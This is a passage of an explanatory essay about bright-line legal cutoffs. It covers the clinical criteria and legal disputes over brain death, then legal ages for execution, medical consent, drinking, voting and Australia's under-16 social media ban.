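3. **Imitators.** The patient's core temperature must be at least 36°C. An adult's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) must be at least 100 mm Hg, and the average pressure at least 75. The doctor rules out severe chemical imbalances and waits at least five half-lives for sedatives to clear, which leaves about 3% of the drug. Blood alcohol can be no higher than 80 mg per decilitre, the drink-driving limit in most states.
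4. **Coma.** The patient does not respond to sight, sound or touch. Painful pressure produces no movement except reflexes that come from the spinal cord.
5. **Brainstem reflexes.** The pupils do not react to bright light. The eyes do not move when the doctor turns the head or puts ice water in the ear. The patient does not blink when something touches the eye, and does not gag or cough.
6. **Apnea test.** The doctor disconnects the ventilator to see whether the patient tries to breathe.

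The apnea test works because rising carbon dioxide in the blood is the body's main signal to breathe. Merck Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* describes the procedure. The team gives pure oxygen for at least ten minutes and checks that carbon dioxide starts in the normal range of 35 to 45 mm Hg. It then disconnects the ventilator and feeds oxygen through a thin tube, so that carbon dioxide builds up while the organs still get oxygen.

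The patient meets the criterion if they have not taken a breath by the time carbon dioxide in the blood has reached at least 60 mm Hg and risen at least 20 mm Hg above its starting level, and the blood's pH has fallen below 7.30. Someone who starts at 45 must therefore reach 65. A patient who takes even one breath is not brain-dead. If blood pressure or oxygen falls too far, the team stops the test and uses a scan for blood flow in the brain instead. The 2023 guideline no longer accepts an EEG for this purpose, according to *Update on the Brain Death and Death by Neurological Criteria 2023 Guidelines*, a summary from the Society of Critical Care Anesthesiologists.

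Adults need one examination, and children need two, at least 12 hours apart. The official time of death is when the laboratory reports that the final blood sample has met the cutoffs, so a delay at the laboratory makes it later.

### The function that nobody tests

None of these steps tests the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that helps control temperature, blood pressure and the balance of salt and water. It also produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Without vasopressin, a patient passes large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. Many patients who meet all the criteria for brain death never develop this condition, which suggests that their hypothalamus is still working. This is probably because part of its blood supply comes from outside the skull and can survive the swelling that cuts off blood to the rest of the brain.

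Bernat estimates that up to half of patients have enough remaining function to prevent diabetes insipidus. Fitzsimmons and colleagues found estimates of remaining hypothalamic function ranging from 9% to 90%.

The higher figures may be misleading. Weiß, Rücker and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and Treatment of Arginine Vasopressin Deficiency (Central Diabetes Insipidus)*, reviewed 63 brain-dead organ donors in Leipzig and found signs of vasopressin deficiency in 50 of them (79%). Of the other 13, ten had acute kidney injury, and damaged kidneys may not produce the large volume of urine that usually signals the deficiency, even when the hormone is missing. The remaining three donated their organs within 48 hours of admission, perhaps too soon for the signs to appear. But the researchers inferred the deficiency mostly from urine and sodium levels, so they could not show that the hypothalamus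 had stopped working in those 13 patients.

Even the lowest estimate, 9%, creates a legal problem. The Act requires the loss of "all functions" of the brain, but about one in 11 patients whom doctors declare dead would still have some brain function.

The AAN said in 2019, and repeated in its 2023 guideline, that doctors may declare death even if the hypothalamus still produces hormones. It regards isolated hormone production as inconsequential because these patients will not regain consciousness or breathe. Critics reply that the hypothalamus does more to keep a body alive than any reflex on the checklist, yet a pupil's reaction to light, which does nothing for survival, prevents a declaration of death. The best defence of the checklist is that a reacting pupil is evidence of living tissue close to the parts of the brainstem that support consciousness. That is a good reason to test the pupils,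 but the practice still does not match the words of the statute.

### Survival after the diagnosis

Other evidence challenges the commission's prediction that the body would fail within days. In 1998, the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases in which the heart kept beating long after a diagnosis of brain death. Joffe, Khaira and de Caen (2021) give his counts in *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*: 161 patients survived for a week, 67 for two weeks, 32 for four weeks, 15 for two months and seven for more than six months. Some bodies in this state have healed wounds, fought infections, gone through puberty or carried a pregnancy until the baby could survive.

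The longest survival was that of a boy who lost all brain function from meningitis at age four. He lived mostly at home, with a ventilator and a feeding tube, until his heart stopped 20 years later. The autopsy found no identifiable brain tissue, so a functioning hypothalamus cannot explain his survival.

Doctors in Oakland, California, declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead in December 2013, after complications from throat surgery. California issued a death certificate, but her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allowed treatment to continue. She grew and entered puberty, and died there in June 2018, which gave her a second date of death. Shewmon studied videos from her family and concluded that she had sometimes responded to commands, though other neurologists doubted this. The law professor Thaddeus Pope contends that her doctors in Oakland performed the tests correctly,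 but that the tests could not establish what the law required.

The boy's case is therefore evidence against the theory that a body without a brain is no longer a living organism. McMath's case is more disputed evidence that a patient can meet the criteria while part of the brain survives. Better tests could detect surviving brain function, but they could not settle whether a body without a brain is a living organism.

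Shewmon's cases cannot show how often patients could survive for long, because doctors usually switch off the ventilator or remove the organs soon after the diagnosis. The same feedback loop affects viability limits. It also makes the tests' error rate very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one patient in 1,000 would recover some brain function, researchers would have to keep about 3,000 patients on ventilators after the diagnosis and see no recoveries.

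### Different hospitals, different countries

Some mistakes happen because doctors do not follow the protocol. Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe a survey in which only 25% of physicians at academic medical centres reported following the AAN's guideline, and about 10% did not complete an apnea test. More than a quarter said they had ordered another test to confirm death when a patient breathed during the apnea test, although a breath means the patient is alive. In a simulation for trainee doctors, only 44% noticed that the mannequin was breathing.

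*Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing* (Nguyen and Zainer, 2025) examines the case of Zack Dunlap, whom doctors declared brain-dead at 21 after a head injury. They could not do an apnea test because his heart rate was too slow, so they relied on a scan, which they read as showing no blood flow in the brain. His parents agreed to donate his organs. During the preparations, a cousin applied a painful stimulus and he moved purposefully. He recovered, and now has a job and a family. Better compliance might not have prevented the error, because the scan was a permitted substitute for the apnea test.

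The cutoffs also differ between countries. *Guidelines for the assessment and acceptance of potential brain-dead organ donors*, from 2016, lists minimum carbon dioxide levels of 60 mm Hg in the United States and Canada, 55 in Brazil and 50 in Britain. A patient who starts breathing only at 57 could fail to breathe in a British or Brazilian test but breathe in an American one. Canada and Australia also required a fall in pH, according to *The effect of incorporating an arterial pH target during apnea test*, before the United States did so in 2023.

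Other preconditions often have no numerical cutoff. *Quality improvement in the determination of death by neurologic criteria* reports that 72% of national policies tell doctors to rule out chemical and hormonal disturbances, but only 8% give specific limits for electrolytes such as sodium. In countries without such limits, the statute appears to draw a bright line, but doctors apply a standard that requires judgment.

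### What has to stop for a person to be dead?

Better tests would not settle which loss amounts to death. Four of the main views classify patients as follows.

| Patient | Whole brain | Brainstem | Higher brain | Circulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and breathing have stopped for good | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| On a ventilator, with no brain function | Dead | Dead | Dead | Alive |
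| Meets the bedside criteria, but the hypothalamus works | Alive | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| Brainstem has failed, but the upper brain partly works | Alive | Dead | Depends on whether consciousness is still possible | Alive |
| Permanently unconscious, but breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Dead | Alive |

Defenders of the American whole-brain definition say that a ventilator creates a false appearance of life in a body that has stopped being an organism. Joffe and colleagues reply that a ventilator only moves air. In a corpse, it would not produce a heartbeat or make the lungs absorb oxygen. They also adapt Shewmon's argument about patients whose spinal cord has been cut at the top of the neck. Such a patient's brain has lost most of its control over the body, yet the patient is plainly a living organism. If that patient's body is an integrated whole, a body whose brain has stopped working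 should be one too.

The obvious difference is that the patient with the spinal injury is conscious. Bernat's more recent defence makes consciousness central because no machine can replace it. Joffe and colleagues raise the strong objection that this abandons the original theory and leaves no good reason to require the loss of other brain functions too.

British doctors use a brainstem criterion, following the neurologist Christopher Pallis, who pointed out that the brainstem supports both breathing and the capacity for consciousness. This criterion fits the bedside tests much better than the American definition does, and a working hypothalamus doesn't contradict it. The two definitions usually agree. They differ when a stroke destroys the brainstem but spares the upper brain, so the American guideline also requires scans showing catastrophic damage above the brainstem. The main theoretical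 objection to the British criterion is that it specifies what to test without explaining why losing those functions amounts to death.

The higher-brain view holds that a person dies when the capacity for consciousness is permanently gone. Its best argument is a thought experiment in which surgeons move your brain into another body, and you would presumably go with your brain. But the view also implies that a patient in a permanent vegetative state, who breathes unaided and has sleep-wake cycles, is already dead and could be buried. The diagnosis is also unreliable, and Muramoto cites error rates of up to 40%. No country has adopted this definition.

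In The Hastings Center's *Revising the Legal Standard for Determining Death*, Shewmon and the bioethicist Franklin Miller suggest returning to a standard under which nobody is dead until circulation, breathing and brain function have all permanently stopped. Almost everyone accepts that such a person is dead. Under this standard, surgeons could no longer take organs from brain-dead donors with beating hearts unless they gave up the dead donor rule, but they could still take organs after a planned withdrawal of life support. That practice also needs a cutoff, usually about five minutes after circulation stops, when it might still be possible to restart the heart.

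Some scholars accept that brain-dead patients are biologically alive but want the law to keep treating them as dead, as a legal fiction, because this permits organ donation and lets treatment end. The law would then be stipulating a line, as it does with the voting age. The philosopher Winston Chiong reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks "dead" has borderline cases, which an artificial cutoff can reasonably settle. Joffe and colleagues reject his view because they think whether an organism still exists is a matter of fact, not degree.

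Gaisser makes a more practical objection, that families cannot give informed consent to organ donation if doctors present a legal convention as a biological fact. The law could keep the fiction and still meet this objection if doctors disclosed it. Joffe and colleagues would prefer to drop the dead donor rule and let patients declared brain dead donate with proper consent, although surgeons would then need an exception to the law on killing.

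### The attempt to rewrite the Act

Lawsuits over the mismatch between the definition and the tests eventually came to the attention of the Uniform Law Commission, the body of state-appointed lawyers that had issued the Act. After a year of study, the Commission set up a drafting committee in 2021, led by the Arizona judge Samuel Thumma, and invited more than 100 experts to take part. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the questions before the committee: whether "permanent" should replace "irreversible", whether hormone production counts as a brain function, which medical standards apply, whether testing needs consent, and what to do when families object.

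One option was to change the law to fit the tests. Ariane Lewis, Richard Bonnie and Thaddeus Pope proposed making the AAN's guideline for adults and its counterpart for children the legal standard, including future versions. Medical societies could then have changed the legal standard for death without a vote in any legislature. The proposal also excluded hormone production from the functions that must stop, and allowed testing without consent. In response, 107 experts who disagreed among themselves about what death is signed a statement against it. They agreed that the tests carried an unknown risk of declaring a living person dead and that the hormone exception was arbitrary.

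A second version, an option in the commission's mid-2023 draft, would have defined brain death as permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. A Catholic bioethics centre and the US bishops' conference objected that this replaced whole brain death with "partial brain death" (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). The description is fair, but it applies equally well to what the existing tests measure.

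The reverse option was to change the tests to fit the law. Bioethicists at Georgetown University argued for this in The Hastings Center's *Proposal for Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, asking doctors to check the hypothalamus before anyone amended the statute. Bernat also discusses requiring a scan to prove that no blood reaches the brain, but notes that there is little evidence on how accurate such scans are and that the requirement would significantly reduce the number of donors. According to Scientific American, no country requires doctors to test for hormone production.

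The committee also considered **replacing "irreversible" with "permanent"**. A loss is irreversible if nobody could reverse it, and permanent if it will not reverse on its own and nobody will try to reverse it. When a patient who has refused resuscitation dies, doctors check only for permanence, because proving irreversibility would mean attempting the resuscitation that the patient refused. The presidential commission's staff director told Bernat that they had meant "permanent" all along.

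The National Association of Catholic Nurses wrote in opposition in *A letter to the Members of the Uniform Law Committee* (2023), as did right-to-life groups. Gaisser explains the worry that death would depend on someone's decision to stop treatment. Two patients whose hearts stopped a few minutes ago could be in the same physical condition, yet only the one without a team about to revive him would be dead. That result is strange, but doctors already accept it whenever they honour a refusal of resuscitation.

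The dispute over consent centred on the apnea test. The test raises carbon dioxide, which can increase pressure inside the skull and might destroy whatever function an injured brain has left. The patient is legally alive when it begins. Courts in Montana and Kansas have required consent, while courts in Virginia and Nevada have not. The AAN considers the test safe when doctors perform it properly, and points out that nobody asks permission to check whether a heart has stopped. Muramoto answers that checking for a heartbeat carries no comparable risk.

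The commission discussed the draft at its annual meeting in July 2023. That autumn, Thumma and two colleagues told participants in an email, quoted by Heartland Daily News, that they had "decided to pause" the effort and would schedule no further meetings. Scientific American attributes the pause to concern that views about death differed too much for states to widely adopt a revision. In a survey, medical, organ procurement and advocacy organisations supported revising the Act, but medical organisations and patient advocacy groups were "deeply divided" over how (Medical Xpress, 2023). One member of the committee had already warned that reopening the Act could make state laws less uniform (Advisory Board, 2022).

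The AAN and its partners published their new guideline at about the same time. It used "permanent", allowed doctors to declare death despite hormone production, and required consent only where local rules do. These three changes had stalled in the commission but now entered medical practice. Fitzsimmons and colleagues argue that a guideline cannot override a statute, and the wording of the Act supports them. It lets doctors choose how to determine whether all brain functions have stopped, but does not let them disregard some of those functions. Nevada has avoided part of this conflict by writing the AAN's guideline into its law.

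People still disagree about whether the pause was a failure. Wijdicks and Burkle (2024), in *The Language of the UDDA is Sufficiently Precise and Pragmatic*, call it a "necessary success" because changing the Act would have caused a legal crisis. Fitzsimmons and colleagues want to keep the wording and add tests of the hypothalamus. *The Enigma of Brain Death* is a commentary in the Hastings Center Report responding to a historical article in the November–December 2025 issue. It argues that the original Act rested on the belief that the body soon dies without the brain, and that agreement became impossible once the commissioners learned that this was wrong.

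Medical organisations are treating the guideline as settled. Indiana's state medical association has adopted it as policy, under the headline *New definition of brain death adopted*. But Indiana's legal definition still requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain.

### New Jersey's choice of lines

New Jersey has dealt with the disagreement by keeping two legal standards for death. Under a 1991 law, passed largely because of lobbying by Orthodox Jews, doctors may not use brain criteria to declare a person dead if that would violate the person's religious beliefs. They must wait until circulation and breathing stop, and insurers must keep covering the ventilator until then.

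The exemption differs from a rebuttable presumption because the family does not have to prove that the test results were wrong. It replaces one fixed criterion with another, so doctors still have a clear rule.

Other states defer less to families. California and New York require hospitals to make a reasonable accommodation, usually a short delay, but the patient remains legally dead. Nevada generally requires hospitals to end treatment within 24 hours. Indiana offers no exemption. When doctors there declared 17-year-old Treasure Perry brain-dead in 2022, her mother objected that removing life support went against her beliefs, but a court ordered the hospital to stop treatment.

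The case for an exemption is that experts disagree about whether these patients are dead, so the state should hesitate to impose one answer on people who reject it. Few families ask for exemptions, which limits how many intensive care beds they take up. An exemption is also unlikely to reduce organ donation much, because families who believe their relative is alive would seldom agree to donate. The case against an exemption is that it makes a person's legal status depend on where they are treated, as it did for McMath. The AAN also argues that continued treatment can prolong false hope and mistreat a body.

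New Jersey's version is hard to defend in one respect, because it protects only religious objections. A family persuaded by Shewmon's biological evidence would not qualify, although they reach the same conclusion. The ethicists Robert Veatch and Lainie Ross would let everyone choose among several definitions in advance. Bernat fears that so much choice would cause chaos in intensive care units. Letting people choose only between the two criteria already in the Act would avoid most of that difficulty, since doctors everywhere already use both.

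## Legal ages: one line for people who mature at different rates

Legislators use age to decide who may vote, drink, marry or be punished as an adult, although they usually care about maturity, which people reach at different times. A clerk can confirm that someone has turned 18 with just a birth certificate, whereas doctors need a series of tests and a good deal of judgment to declare a patient brain-dead.

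### Why age is an unusual proxy

Age has several advantages as a proxy. Officials can measure it to the day, and checking it costs almost nothing where the state registers births. It is also harder to manipulate than an IQ score, which a defendant might lower by deliberately doing badly on the test. And everyone who lives long enough crosses the line, so a legal age usually delays a right instead of denying it. A mature 17-year-old who cannot vote yet has to wait a year at most, and older voters had to wait too.

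The weakness of a legal age is that it tracks maturity only loosely. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children between the ages of 11 and 18, testing their self-control, risk-taking and emotional processing three times. The researchers then predicted each child's age from the scores to within about ten months, with a correlation of 0.71. Squaring that figure gives 0.50, so age and measured maturity shared only about half of their variation.

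Physical development is not clearly a better guide than age. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* found that, among teenagers of the same age, those with more mature skeletons had better working memory and processed information faster, while verbal ability depended on age in years. But in the study of 141 children, boys in advanced puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than other boys of their age. A physically advanced boy might therefore have a better memory but less self-control than his classmates, and a rule based on physical development would misjudge one of these traits.

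### Reasoning matures before self-control

Whether a 16-year-old is mature enough to make a decision depends partly on which abilities the decision requires. *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) measured two abilities in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries: cognitive capacity, which covers the skills behind logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, which is the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16 and psychosocial maturity after 18.

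Icenogle and colleagues call the difference a "maturity gap" and conclude that the law can reasonably set a lower age for decisions people have time to think about and a higher one for situations where self-control matters more. Voting and consenting to planned medical treatment seem to belong in the first group, since a teenager can take days over either and ask for advice. Drinking with friends belongs in the second. On this view, a country can consistently let people vote at 16 but not buy alcohol until 18 or 21.

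The study doesn't give the exact numbers. It compared people of different ages at one time rather than following them as they grew up, so differences between generations may explain part of the pattern. The results are also averages. Even when the average 16-year-old reasons as well as the average adult, many 16-year-olds and many adults reason worse than that. The research can't establish how much maturity a decision requires. Some decisions also require both abilities, as when a frightened 16-year-old has to decide about surgery.

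### A fixed age for the death penalty

In 1993 Christopher Simmons, a 17-year-old in Missouri, proposed a burglary and murder to two friends and assured them they could get away with it because they were minors. He and one of them broke into a woman's home, tied her up and threw her from a bridge into a river. A jury sentenced him to death.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn a death sentence and bar the death penalty for any crime committed before the age of 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion gave three reasons for treating teenagers as less blameworthy: they are more reckless, they give in more easily to pressure from others, and their characters are still forming. He acknowledged that these traits do not disappear at 18, and that some younger people are already more mature than some adults will ever be. The Court accepted that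 its line was open to "the objections always raised against categorical rules", but chose 18 because society already uses that age for many other purposes.

Kennedy's main argument against judging each teenager separately was that juries might let the brutality of a murder outweigh any evidence of the defendant's immaturity. At Simmons's trial, the prosecutor had told the jury that Simmons was more frightening because he was only 17. Kennedy also doubted that experts could do better, since psychiatrists' own rules forbid them to diagnose antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18.

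Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called the line at 18 "indefensibly arbitrary" in a dissent that, according to the O'Connor Institute, no other justice joined. She agreed that teenagers are less mature than adults on average, but did not think this meant that every 17-year-old murderer is too immature to deserve execution. Juries in death penalty cases already hear evidence about the defendant's character and background, and she trusted them to give youth its proper weight. She also distinguished age from intellectual disability, which the Court had made a bar to execution three years earlier, because doctors define the disability by limitations that reduce a person's blame, and a 17-year-old is not immature by definition.

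O'Connor was right that the fixed age saves little work, because a court has to hold a sentencing hearing anyway. The case for it is that it prevents juries from wrongly deciding that a teenager was mature, a mistake that may lead the state to execute someone who was not fully to blame. The rule will wrongly treat some mature teenagers as immature, but they will spend decades in prison rather than be executed. Someone who thinks the jury's mistake is much worse, and that juries often make it, has good reason to prefer the rule.

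Justice Antonin Scalia, in a separate dissent, accused the American Psychological Association of inconsistency. In an earlier case, the association had told the Court that adolescents were mature enough to decide about abortion without their parents. Now it argued that they were too immature to be fully responsible for murder. The maturity gap is a reasonable answer, since a decision about abortion allows time for advice and murder is often impulsive. But it fits Simmons poorly, because he planned his crime and discussed it beforehand.

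The same research suggests 18 is too low. If self-control is still developing after 18, the line does not protect many immature 19-year-olds. They still get the individual assessment that O'Connor wanted for everyone, because a jury may treat their youth as a reason for mercy. The United States therefore has an absolute bar below 18 and case-by-case judgment from 18 on.

### Judging each child: *Gillick*

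In English law, a statute lets people aged 16 or 17 consent to medical treatment as adults can. Below 16, consent depends on a judgment about the individual patient. In 1980 the health department advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful.

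The Court of Appeal agreed with her. Lord Justice Parker thought parents had to keep control until some fixed age, because the alternative, deciding whether each child understood each matter, was "singularly unattractive and impracticable".

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). The judges split three to two, according to Oxford University Press. Lord Fraser thought it close to absurd that a 15-year-old could not validly agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to fully grasp what the treatment involves. Doctors now call such a child "Gillick competent".

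The law already set fixed ages in the eighteenth century, Scarman noted, when a boy could take the oath of allegiance at 12, consent to marriage at 14, act as executor of a will at 18 and reach full legal adulthood at 21. He thought lawmakers had set these ages where they needed certainty. But growing up is a continuous process, he argued, and he accepted some uncertainty because a rigid limit would cause injustice in some cases and damage some girls' health. If the country wanted a fixed age, he added, Parliament should choose it, because judges hear only the evidence that the two sides bring.

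The judges did not make the test easy to pass. For contraception, Scarman required a girl to understand the moral and family questions, the emotional effects of pregnancy and the health risks of sex at her age, as well as the medical advice. Fraser set out five conditions. A doctor may go ahead without the parents only if:

1. the girl understands the advice;
2. the doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents or let the doctor tell them;
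3. she is very likely to have sex with or without contraception;
4. her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without it;
5. her best interests require it.

Only the first of these is about her maturity, and the rest are about what is good for her. A doctor who thinks a girl needs contraception may therefore be quicker to find that she understands it than a doctor who disapproves, and she cannot know in advance which kind she will see.

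Secrecy makes such mistakes hard to find. Scarman relied on the medical profession to punish doctors who abused their power, but somebody has to complain first, and the parents do not know about the consultation. The law became less coherent in 1992, when the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a 16-year-old girl with anorexia despite her refusal. A young person may therefore be able to consent to treatment but not to refuse it.

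*Gillick* is still the better approach for a doctor's surgery. The doctor can talk to the girl, and can see her again if the first conversation leaves doubts. A fixed age limit would also do harm, since some girls would predictably stay away from doctors if their parents had to know. A capital jury learns about the defendant after a murder, through lawyers who want opposite results, and cannot correct a mistake after the execution.

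### What happens on a twenty-first birthday

When people reach a legal age, their rights change at once but their maturity hardly changes. Researchers can therefore measure a law's effect by comparing people just below the age with people just above it. In the United States, where people may buy alcohol from the age of 21, those a few weeks before and after their twenty-first birthdays are nearly identical except for their right to buy it. Comparing all 19-year-olds with all 23-year-olds would mix the law's effect with the effects of four years of growing up, new jobs and moves away from home.

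This method is called regression discontinuity. Let *a* be a person's age and *D* a variable that equals 0 before the twenty-first birthday and 1 afterwards. The researcher fits

death rate = *f*(*a*) + *τ* × *D*

where *f* is a smooth curve that captures everything that changes gradually with age, and *τ* (tau) is the sudden jump at 21. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at that birthday. Birthday parties are an obvious problem, so researchers have to separate deaths on the day itself from a lasting increase.

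Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found that at age 21 the number of days on which people drank rose by 21% and the death rate rose by 9%. The working-paper version reports that deaths in motor vehicle accidents rose by 14%, suicides by 15%, and alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30%.

Carpenter and Dobkin estimate that 10% more drinking days increases young adults' mortality by 4.3%. They divide the 9% rise in deaths by the 21% rise in drinking days, which gives about 0.43. The division is valid only if the law affects deaths solely through the number of drinking days. If people also drink more on each occasion, or move from a friend's house to a bar and then drive home, those changes cause some of the extra deaths. The drinking figures are also self-reported. If 20-year-olds hide their illegal drinking, the true rise at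 21 is smaller than 21%, and each extra day of drinking is more dangerous than the estimate implies.

DeSimone's *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* repeats the test with later data. Deaths with no mention of alcohol in the records barely changed at 21, as expected if alcohol causes the jump. The rise in road deaths was not statistically significant over the whole period, because the estimates became much less precise during the financial crisis, but it has been highly significant since 2010. The rise in suicides came from gun suicides. It has shrunk considerably since the crisis, but the increase in gun suicides is still significant.

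These studies are strong evidence that legal access to alcohol kills some people who have just turned 21, but they do not establish that 21 is the right age. The jump in deaths at 21 measures how people of about that age respond to legal access, and 18-year-olds might respond differently. Some of the deaths may also come from inexperience with bars and legal drinking. If so, a drinking age of 18 would move part of the jump to 18, and a limit of 21 postpones some deaths instead of preventing them. The death rates also leave out people of other ages killed by drunk 21-year-old drivers. Finally, the method cannot measure the value of the freedom that 18- to 20-year-olds lose.

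### Voting at 16

Countries have good reason to set a voting age rather than test each voter's maturity. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and any test of political maturity would give similar power to whoever marked it. An age limit doesn't depend on an official's judgment. A mistake about one voter also does little harm, because a single immature vote almost never changes a result. The remaining disagreement is about what the voting age should be.

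Austria lowered its national voting age from 18 to 16 in 2007. The *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) from the Electoral Reform Society, a British group that campaigns for a voting age of 16, summarises the research since then. In Austria, Scotland and Germany, people who could first vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to vote in their twenties than people who had to wait until 18. In Austria they were also less cynical about politics and more satisfied with democracy than older voters. The society thinks this is because most 16-year-olds live at home and go to school, where adults can help them through a first election, while many 18-year-olds have just moved. In Britain only 60% of 18- and 19-year-olds are on the electoral register, compared with 96% of people aged 65 and over.

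Before Scotland lowered the voting age to 16, two-thirds of adults opposed the change. Afterwards, up to 60% supported it. Political participation also varied less by social background among young Scots than among young people elsewhere in the United Kingdom, at least at first.

Most of this evidence concerns turnout and trust, so it supports a lower voting age as a way to form habits. It does not establish that 16-year-olds vote sensibly. The best support for that claim comes from the maturity research, since voting is a decision people can make slowly. But that research would not rule out a voting age of 15 or 17.

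Most people are older than the legal voting age when they first vote in a general election. A British parliament can last five years, so someone who turns 18 the day after a general election may be almost 23 at the next one. If the voting age were 16, the longest wait would end just before age 21.

The British government's Representation of the People Bill would set the voting age at 16 for all UK elections. Sixteen-year-olds can already vote in elections to the Scottish and Welsh parliaments. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026), young people could register from age 14, so that they could vote even if an election fell on their sixteenth birthday. Voters aged 16 and 17 could also donate to political parties, but those who registered at 14 or 15 could not donate until they turned 16.

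The House of Commons held its final vote on the bill on 2 September 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords (Ayes and Noes, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). Opponents there accused the government of "gerrymandering the franchise" (Llewelyn, *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*, 2026), by which they meant choosing its own voters. Any voting age that an ordinary law can change has this weakness, because the people who set it were elected under the old limit and may expect to gain from the new one.

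The amendments in the House of Lords' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) papers show how hard it is to defend an exact number. Lord Udny-Lister wanted to keep the voting age at 18, which is also the minimum age for standing for the Commons, or to hold a referendum within two years. Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox proposed 17, to "probe why 16 has been chosen", but the same question applies to 17. By late November the Lords had not considered an amendment from Lord Pack that would require a review of, among other things, how well the new voters understand the voting system (UK Parliament's *Lord Pack's amendment, After Clause 84*).

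### Social media at 16

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from social media accounts. Services such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from holding accounts, so the age is a bright line but the platforms' duty is a standard. Children and their parents, who are the most likely to know a child's age, have no legal duty and face no penalty.

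One argument for such a law is that it helps families coordinate. A parent who bans Instagram when other parents don't may isolate a child whose friends all use it, and a ban that covers everyone removes that fear. The maturity research gives mixed support for the choice of age. Social media puts teenagers in front of their friends at emotional moments, so Icenogle and colleagues' reasoning would seem to favour a higher age than for voting, but Australia chose the same age for social media that Britain is choosing for voting.

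### When software has to guess

The case for using age as a proxy for maturity depended on someone being able to check a birth certificate, which most social media companies have never done. They traditionally relied on the date of birth that new users entered, but Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, no longer accepts this as sufficient.

Companies can check a user's age in three main ways. They can ask for an identity document, which is accurate but intrusive, and Australian law requires them to offer another option. They can infer age from behaviour, such as the ages of a user's friends or a birthday message that mentions a number. Or they can estimate it from the user's face, with software trained on many photographs of people whose ages are known. Faces also mature at different rates, so companies that use this method apply the legal cutoff to a rough estimate of age instead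 of exact age, which is itself a proxy for maturity.

A company can allow for errors in the estimate by adding a guard band. British shops do this with alcohol under a policy called Challenge 25. The legal age is 18, but staff ask anyone who looks younger than 25 for identification. The table shows how a smaller margin would work for a limit of 16, assuming the software's estimates vary around a person's true age with a standard deviation of two years.

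| True age | Passes if the estimate must be at least 16 | Passes if the estimate must be at least 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 31% | 2% |
| Just turned 16 | 50% | 7% |
| 17 | 69% | 16% |
| 20 | 98% | 69% |
| 23 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

Without a margin, almost a third of 15-year-olds would get through. A three-year margin stops nearly all of them, but 84% of 17-year-olds, who are allowed an account, would have to prove their age another way. Many of them have no driving licence. The margin therefore works only if the second check is easy for people who are old enough and the company doesn't refuse everyone whose age the software can't confirm.

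### Do children evade the limit?

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put its own total for the first year at 1,536,000. These totals don't measure how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and can open a new one.

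Surveys show a much smaller change. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later.

| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
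| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Six months after Australia's teen social media ban began, a study found that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 still used social media (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*). Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth. Children can watch some platforms without logging in, and can borrow a parent's or sibling's account.

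Most children who kept their accounts did so with little effort. In the regulator's survey, which let children give more than one reason, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said the platform had overestimated their age. Few used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, or got help from a parent. The eSafety Commissioner blames the platforms' poor age checks more than the children. But the survey results can't be used to predict how many children would use a VPN if the checks improved, because so few have had any reason to try.

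The law may have had side effects. The share of children using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. That is worrying for a law meant to protect children, because a parent who thinks a child has stopped using social media is less likely to notice bullying or messages from strangers.

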